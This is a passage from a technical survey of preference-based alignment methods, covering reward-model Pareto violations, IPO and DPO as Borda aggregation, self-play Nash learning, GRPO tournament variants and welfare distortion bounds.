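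Hollender and Kraiczy treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer wants the model to follow. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward. They prove that more flexible reward functions don't solve this problem by themselves. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters, some set of responses still produces it.

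Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the comparison data. For a judge with linear preferences, only the direction from one embedding to the other determines which response is better. The distance between them affects only how much the comparison counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and the distance is the same in every comparison, provided at least two judges have different preferences. The guarantee applies to the whole embedding space, including pairs that nobody compared. Both conditions matter, since linear rewards can still violate Pareto optimality when the directions are uniform but the distances are unequal.

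Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest evening out the directions by giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting new comparisons, but they leave the method and the number of comparisons needed to future work. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, so no realistic dataset will come close to covering every direction.

The remedy also doesn't restore agreement with pairwise majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this agreement fails even with perfectly uniform data, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the remedy as a reweighting that enforces both majority agreement and Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority agreement is always desirable, because with two groups of judges it would require the reward to switch from the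 first group's view to the second's as soon as the second group's share passed 50%.

Another approach is to drop the loss function and impose the wanted properties directly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) does this with linear programs whose constraints require the reward to respect particular preferences. Any solution to its simpler program respects unanimous preferences, and also majority preferences if they contain no cycle. The simpler program doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first, because a cycle among the other responses removes the majority requirement. A second program adds this guarantee. To write the constraints, a developer first has to know which response the majority prefers in each pair.

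A finer embedding doesn't always make the reward model fit better. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss into two parts, one from treating different responses as identical and one from giving each response a single score when no set of scores can explain the preferences. A finer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an embedding of intermediate size often had the lowest total excess loss.

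### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy itself. It replaces each output's reward with a multiple of log(π(i)/ref(i)), where π is the policy in training and ref is a reference policy, usually the base model. The earlier derivation therefore still applies, and with independent draws from u and an unrestricted policy, the outputs with the highest weighted Borda score grow in probability by the largest factor.

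Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) makes the link with Borda even more direct. Azar and colleagues introduced it to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on Bradley-Terry. It maximizes the policy's average probability of beating an opponent drawn from u, minus a KL penalty. The first part of this objective is by definition the policy's average weighted Borda score. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give the solution:

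π(i) is proportional to ref(i) × exp(β B(i,u)).

Here β is 1 divided by the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β moves the policy further from the reference.

In practice, IPO learns from individual verdicts by minimizing a squared error. Let h(i) = log(π(i)/ref(i)). For each comparison, the loss is the squared difference between β/2 and the winner's h minus the loser's h. Since i wins a share P(i,j) of its comparisons with j, the best value of h(i) − h(j) for that pair alone would be

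P(i,j) × β/2 − P(j,i) × β/2 = β(P(i,j) − 1/2).

One value of h per output usually can't achieve this for every pair, but the errors again cancel on average over each output's opponents. So h(i) equals β B(i,u) plus a constant, which is the formula above. The target for any pair stays between −β/2 and β/2 even if one output always wins, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening such a pair's difference in h.

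For the five voters, with uniform sampling, a uniform reference and β = 10, the trained policy returns red 65% of the time, blue 33% and green 2%. If the reference had strongly favored blue, the trained policy could still return blue most often. The Borda order determines how much training raises or lowers each output's probability relative to the reference, and the rankings below refer to this change.

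### Opponents that put the Condorcet winner first

Since IPO follows the weighted Borda score, the choice of opponents can decide which output comes first. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix. In the four-output example, b ranks above c when d and e make up more than 2% of the samples. If c's lead over each of the others were ε instead of 0.01, the threshold would be 2ε. So if d or e is sampled at all, a Condorcet winner with a small enough lead loses first place. By the earlier derivation, the same is true of unrestricted reward models and DPO.

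If the sampling distribution can depend on the preferences, there is always one that ranks the Condorcet winner first. The simplest choice is to draw the Condorcet winner almost every time, which gives it the highest weighted Borda score, as shown earlier. Less extreme choices are often enough. In the five-voter example, blue comes first if green makes up less than 20% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that when no output beats all the others, a suitable distribution still ranks every member of the Smith set above every output outside it.

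But choosing such a distribution requires knowing something about the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, for example with a dueling bandit, and leave the details to future work. Anyone who has already found the Condorcet winner for a prompt could return it, so the extra training is useful only if it improves the model on other prompts. Chen and colleagues also argue that good models naturally write better responses more often, which moves the sampling in the right direction. That might well get green below 20%, but the model would have to be much better to get d and e below 2%.

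The highest-scoring output may also lead by very little. In the four-output example, c's score can exceed b's by at most 0.01, even if d and e never appear. With β = 10, training therefore raises the odds of c relative to b by at most about 10%.

For any number of outputs above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent majority order in which the choice of the sampling distribution u can put the best output anywhere in the ranking except last. It can't come last because the average score, weighted by u, is always 1/2, and an output that beats all the others scores at least that much. For some other preferences with a consistent majority order, no sampling distribution that includes every output reproduces the whole order.

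Strong stochastic transitivity removes the problem, because a better output then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Its average win rate is therefore at least as high, however the opponents are weighted. Chen and colleagues prove that under this condition IPO never reverses the order of two outputs, whatever the sampling distribution.

Even then, the opponents affect how strongly the policy favors the best outputs. In the earlier example of 16 answers, g beats h with probability 0.6 and both always beat the other 14. Only duels against g or h can separate their scores, so g's score exceeds h's by 0.1 times the share of samples that are g or h. With uniform sampling that share is 1/8, and with β = 50, training multiplies the odds of g over h by about 1.9. If a better model writes g or h half the time, the factor rises to about 12. Chen and colleagues prove that this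 happens more generally when a few good responses compete with each other and many others are weak. Sampling from a better model then separates the good responses more sharply but makes the policy's answers less varied, and the effect can compound over repeated rounds of training.

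## Online preference optimization and the choice of opponent

In online preference optimization, the model writes new outputs throughout training and a judge compares them, so the data change as the model improves. The designer has to choose which opponents the new outputs are compared against. Drawing opponents from a fixed distribution gives training a fixed target, the output with the highest weighted Borda score. If the opponents come from the model itself, the target moves as the model changes, and training can only settle at a von Neumann winner, a mixture of outputs that wins at least half the time against any output.

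### A fixed opponent

One round of IPO multiplies each output's probability by exp(η × its weighted Borda score), where η is the step size. If each round starts from the previous model but draws opponents from the same distribution, these factors accumulate, and small differences in score become large differences in probability. In the three-output cycle, x beats y with probability 0.9, y beats z with 0.6, and z beats x with 0.7. Against uniform opponents, x scores 0.57 and z scores 0.53. With η = 1, the odds of x over z rise by only 3.4% per round, but after 100 rounds x is 28 times as likely as z. The model eventually produces only x, although the judge prefers z to x 70% of the time.

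This is a sensible target if the fixed opponent is what the developer wants to beat, such as a competitor's model. But the comparisons become less useful as training goes on. Once nearly all the model's outputs beat the opponent, most verdicts don't help distinguish a good output from a better one. Comparing the model's current outputs with each other avoids this problem.

### The model as its own opponent

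The basic self-play update is

π_next(i) is proportional to π(i) × exp(η P(i,π)),

where π is the current model and P(i,π) is the probability that output i beats a fresh output from π. This is a round of IPO in which the current model is both the reference and the opponent. Starting from equal probabilities on the three-output cycle, with η = 1, the update gives:

| Rounds completed | x | y | z |
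|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 35.5% | 30.1% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 18.9% | 41.6% |

In the first round x, the Borda winner, does best because the opponents are still uniform. But x's high score comes from easy wins over y, which is becoming rare. By the fifth round z has overtaken x, whose win rate has fallen just below 50%. Then x declines, and once z is more than four times as common as x, y starts to grow because it beats z. When y is more than half as common as z, x grows again.

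The average of the models over all rounds does approach the von Neumann winner, with weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, if the steps are small enough. The argument is the same as for sparring, except that the model plays itself and so wins exactly half its duels in every round. Because the update is a no-regret algorithm, no single output beats the average of the models from T rounds more than 1/2 + g of the time, where g shrinks toward zero as T grows.

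With n outputs and the best step size, g is at most √(log n / 2T). For three outputs and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.007, with η at about 0.03. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that one copy of any no-regret algorithm is enough, because the game is the same for both players. For language models, this avoids training and storing a second large model.

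### Why the latest model may keep circling

To use the average, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. In practice, developers keep the latest model, which may never converge.

In the three-output cycle with very small steps, the product

π(x) × π(y)² × π(z)⁴

never changes. The exponents are in the ratio of the von Neumann weights. The von Neumann winner ties with every opponent here, so the average of the three win rates with these weights is always 1/2, and the changes in log probability cancel out. The product is 0.00046 at the start but 0.00124 at the von Neumann winner, so the model can't get there. It circles instead, with x varying between 2% and 39%, y between 10% and 55%, and z between 31% and 81%. Larger steps are worse, because the product then falls slightly in each round and the circles widen.

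A KL penalty can stop this. Let τ be the weight on the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The update becomes

π_next(i) is proportional to π(i)^(1−ητ) × ref(i)^(ητ) × exp(η P(i,π)).

Each round now also pulls the model back toward the reference, which shrinks the circles. With small enough steps, the model spirals in to a single equilibrium. But this equilibrium is a compromise between the von Neumann winner and the reference. With a uniform reference, the cycle gives:

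| KL weight τ | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| 0 (von Neumann winner) | 14% | 29% | 57% |

At τ = 1, x is still narrowly ahead of z. A heavy penalty keeps the model close to the reference, so its opponents are close to it too, and the outputs rank in roughly their weighted Borda order. Training against the current model therefore differs much from training against a fixed one only if the penalty is light enough for the model to move away from the reference.

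### From the update to a training method

A language model has too many possible outputs for the update to be exact, so practical methods estimate win rates from samples and adjust the model's probabilities by gradient training.

Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023) first trains a model to predict pairwise preferences. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, then uses the regularized update, but with a blend of the current model and the reference as the opponent. In theory, the latest model then converges, so averaging is unnecessary. The algorithm forms the blend one token at a time because normalizing it over whole responses is infeasible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained this way won 59.8% of text summarization comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF.

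Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, samples several outputs from the current model, has a judge compare every pair, and uses each output's win rate as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. In tests on simulated control tasks, not language models, it learned from fewer samples than methods that use a reward model. When the preferences of different groups formed a cycle, SPO learned the mixture of behaviors, while the reward-model method always converged to a single behavior.

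Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply the update to language models with a method called SPPO. It trains the next model so that

log(π_next(i)/π(i)) = η (P(i,π) − 1/2).

The exact update subtracts a normalizing constant that is hard to compute, so SPPO replaces it with η/2. In the first round of the cycle above, the exact constant is 0.503, so 0.5 is a good approximation. With this replacement, an output that wins more than half its duels should become more likely. Losses that fit only the difference between two outputs don't ensure this, because both outputs can become less likely while the gap between them grows. Using 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-adjusted win rate of 38.8% against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

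*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DNO, which matches the change in two outputs' relative log probability to the difference between their win rates against the current model. The experiments use a simpler version. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, GPT-4 adds one, and GPT-4 scores them all. The method keeps pairs with a large difference in score and trains on them with DPO, using the current model as the reference. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%.

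A model that samples only from itself may rarely generate the outputs most worth comparing, so some guarantees for self-play get exponentially worse as the KL penalty weight τ shrinks. A factor of exp(1/τ), for example, is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A recent successor, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), removes this dependence by training with a deliberately exploratory opponent. Unlike an earlier method with a similar guarantee, it needs neither a trained preference model nor a routine that solves the game exactly.

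### Repeated IPO can oscillate or collapse

Chen and colleagues, whose work on sampling also covers single rounds of IPO, analyze what happens when a developer repeats it. Two settings control how much each round depends on the current model:

- α is the current model's weight in the reference. At 0 the reference stays fixed, and at 1 it is always the current model.
- λ is the share of opponents that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.

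The basic self-play update has α = 1 and λ = 1. Chen and colleagues study a symmetric cycle in which each output beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. They prove that the model oscillates if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

With α = 1, any amount of on-policy sampling satisfies this condition. If each output beats the next 70% of the time, α = 0.9 and λ = 1, the model oscillates once η exceeds about 3.8. Either taking half the opponents from a fixed source or lowering α to 0.5 raises that threshold to about 7.5.

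They also prove that the model converges for any preference matrix if

α + ηλ‖A‖/2 < 1,

where A is the matrix of gaps P(i,j) − 1/2 and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value. This condition is cautious. In the example with α = 0.9 and λ = 1, it guarantees convergence only for η below about 0.58.

Preferences with no cycles cause the opposite problem. Under strong stochastic transitivity, repeated training can concentrate nearly all the probability on the top output. Suppose there are only two outputs, the judge prefers the first 60% of the time, the fixed reference is uniform and η = 10. The model settles at writing the first output 73% of the time with α = 0, and 99.995% of the time with α = 0.9. With α = 1, the odds of the first output grow by a factor of 2.7 every round, without limit. The model almost stops writing the second output, even though the judge prefers it 40% of the time. A more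 varied fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds when α is close to 1.

Results on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, followed the same pattern. Raising α or ηλ increased oscillation on 118 matrices with cycles and reduced variety on 4,924 strongly transitive ones. These counts don't measure how common cycles are, because Chen and colleagues compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, and this method can create cycles by itself.

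### Rewards from comparisons within a group

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples K outputs, gives each a reward, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. If an output's reward depends only on that output, the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average direction of training.

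*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subtraction does change the direction if rewards depend on the rest of the group. GRPO then trains the model to write outputs that beat the others in their group in a zero-sum game. Once training no longer changes the model, every output it writes does equally well, which is the basic condition for an equilibrium of that game.

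If GRPO rewards each output by its win rate against the other outputs in its group, the reward estimates the output's win rate against the current model. GRPO therefore updates the model in the same direction as self-play, but its steps are larger by a factor of K/(K − 1), or 14% for K = 8. The von Neumann winner is then a fixed point. A model that always writes x is also a fixed point, because it never samples an output that could beat x. GRPO can cycle too, since its update doesn't optimize any single objective.

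Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, that credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward. It would be useless for win rates alone, because the group's total number of wins is fixed and every output would get zero credit. Team-GRPO is meant for rewards such as a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Under GRPO, such a bonus has none of its intended weight at K = 2, a third at K = 4 and three sevenths at K = 8. A developer who adds the bonus to win rates under GRPO therefore gets slightly stronger competition and much less variety than intended.

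Their experiments used this second kind of reward. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers in opinion surveys, GRPO with K = 2 converged on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full set of comparisons with knockout tournaments. The model writes eight research reports for each prompt, a judge compares them in a random bracket, and each report earns a point for every match it wins. The method repeats this with new brackets, adds up the points and rescales them into rewards.

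A knockout gives strong opponents more weight than a round-robin does, because opponents in later rounds have won their earlier matches. Even so, the von Neumann winner remains an equilibrium, at least before the rescaling. If every output the model writes wins half its duels against other draws from the model, the winners of the first round have the same distribution as the original outputs. The opponents in each later round then have that distribution too, so no output has a higher expected score than the ones the model already writes.

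The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after one and two passes through the training data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours, first pass | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
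| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the best result after the second pass, 55.1, which came from a variant in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. This is 4.5 points above the score for the win rate over all pairs. But they ran ten tournament settings once each, and the average score was 51.8, only about one point ahead. The scores also go up and down as the number of knockouts rises, which suggests a lot of noise between runs. Two or three knockouts do seem to reduce the number of judge calls without hurting quality, but the evidence that they produce a better model is weak.

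### Which target leaves people better off

One argument for von Neumann winners is based on people's average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person assigns each output a value between 0 and 1 and compares outputs according to their own Bradley-Terry model. They prefer an output worth u to one worth v with probability σ(s(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function and s measures how sharply people distinguish outputs. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value that the trained model achieves.

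If the probability of preferring an output were a linear function of u − v, the Borda and Condorcet winners would both have the highest average value. The logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference counts for less than it should. Suppose s = 10, a tenth of users value output a at 1 and the rest value it at 0, and everyone values output b at 0.03. Then b wins 51.7% of comparisons with a, although a's average value is over three times as high. With only these two outputs, b is the Borda, Condorcet and von Neumann winner.

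Gölz and colleagues prove that the von Neumann winner's distortion is at most

(s/2) × (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1),

and that no method can guarantee less from one comparison per person. This is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. The proof for s = 5 goes as follows:

1. For any u and v between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers the first output, minus the chance that the person prefers the second, is at most 2.5u − 0.986v.
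2. Let u be the value of an output from the von Neumann winner and v the value of one from the best possible policy. Averaged over people and outputs, the difference in step 1 is at least zero, because no policy beats the von Neumann winner.
3. So 2.5 times the von Neumann winner's average value is at least 0.986 times the best possible average value. The von Neumann winner achieves at least 39% of the best.

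This proof doesn't work for the Borda winner, which may lose to the best policy. For large s, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about s, twice that of the von Neumann winner, and at most of order s². Under a KL limit, the von Neumann winner's guarantee still holds relative to the best policy within that limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. If the two outputs in each comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound that depends only on s.

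The welfare bounds describe worst cases, and the Borda winner can be much better in a particular case. In the four-output example, c beats each other output with probability 0.51 and b always beats d and e. Suppose 51% of people value c at 1, b at 0.9, and d and e at 0, while 49% value b at 1, d and e at 0.5, and c at 0. With s = 50, their comparisons reproduce the example almost exactly. The average value is 0.95 for b and 0.51 for c, but Nash training without a KL penalty would choose c and give up almost half the available value. The bounds are a good reason to prefer Nash training when we know nothing about how strongly people feel, especially with a tight KL limit, but they don't show that it usually satisfies people more.

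### Diversity

Swamy and colleagues also argue that Nash training preserves variety. If half the population prefers one output and half prefers another, a reward model will rate one slightly higher by chance, and training will make the language model write only that one. But the von Neumann winner is just as sensitive to a small error in the estimated preferences, so without a KL penalty Nash training produces variety only when preferences form a cycle or tie exactly. A stronger penalty or a direct reward for variety preserves more variety in the ordinary case, where one output is somewhat more popular.

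If disagreement follows known differences between users, the model can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained one policy that no fixed mixture substantially beats within any of several possibly overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash training.

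### Cycles or fresh data

Nash methods improved a lot on earlier offline training, but they changed two things at once. They replaced a single score per output with win rates, and they compared fresh outputs from the current model. Most evidence suggests that the fresh outputs matter more.

The annotator in the practical version of DNO gives each answer one score, and scores can't form a cycle, so none of this version's gains come from handling cycles. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe it as an iterative form of DPO that differs in how it builds the pairs. They reimplemented it using runs from 2024, with GPT-4o supplying scores and example answers. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

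In separate tests, removing the teacher's answers, removing data from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of fresh answers per prompt from 1 to 7 changed it by at most 2.1 points. These results suggest that much of the gain came from the stronger teacher model's answers, though fresh answers may still matter, since every run used some.

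Tsai and colleagues also cite two studies of fresh data. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that data coverage and quality don't fully explain the advantage of online training, and suggested that sampling from the current model may help explain it. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that refreshing the model that generates the outputs only every few updates works about as well as refreshing it constantly, and much better than offline training.

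Comparisons between methods don't show a clear advantage for Nash training either. SimPO, which fits a single score per output, brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while SPPO brought the same model to 38.8%. These runs weren't matched, so they don't show that SimPO is better.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is closer to a fair test, because all its methods trained online with the same judge and data. After the second pass, the method that used win rates over all pairs scored 50.6, and the best method that scored each report separately reached 50.7. The other four methods that scored reports separately got between 32 and 42, so comparisons may be more reliable even if they aren't better than a good scoring method. Comparisons also took longer, with the first pass taking 88.6 hours for all pairs and an average of 11.5 hours for separate scores.

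The benchmarks are a weak point. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge in their main runs, and judges tend to favor models trained on their own data. Tsai and colleagues also report that giving the same adversarial response to every prompt once scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

True cycles were also rare in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, so handling them could improve results only a little. A convincing test of Nash training would use prompts on which a reliable panel has cyclic preferences. It would train one model on scores and another on win rates, using the same fresh outputs, and then find the opponent that beats each model most often.

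### Which comparisons to collect

When judges are people, the developer must also decide which pairs to show them. Brodkey and colleagues compare a passive rule, which picks a pair uniformly at random, with an active rule, which draws one output from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest. The active rule therefore doesn't use most of its comparisons on pairs of outputs that the policy would almost never write.

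For m outputs, the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee grows with m − 1 under the active rule and with m(m − 1)/2 under the passive rule. With 16 outputs, a single group, no KL limit and 95% confidence, the active rule needs roughly 800,000 comparisons to ensure that nothing beats the policy more than 55% of the time, and the passive rule needs nearly 7 million. These totals come from loose worst-case bounds, so their ratio of about eight is more informative than either total.

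The active rule also suits a Borda objective, since pairing a favored output with a uniformly random opponent is the Borda reduction. For a weighted Borda score, the opponent should come from the chosen distribution instead. In both cases the learner can choose which output to learn more about, but it has to sample the opponent from the required distribution or correct for how it chose the opponent. A learner looking for a von Neumann winner can instead pick whichever opponent is most likely to expose a weakness in the current policy.
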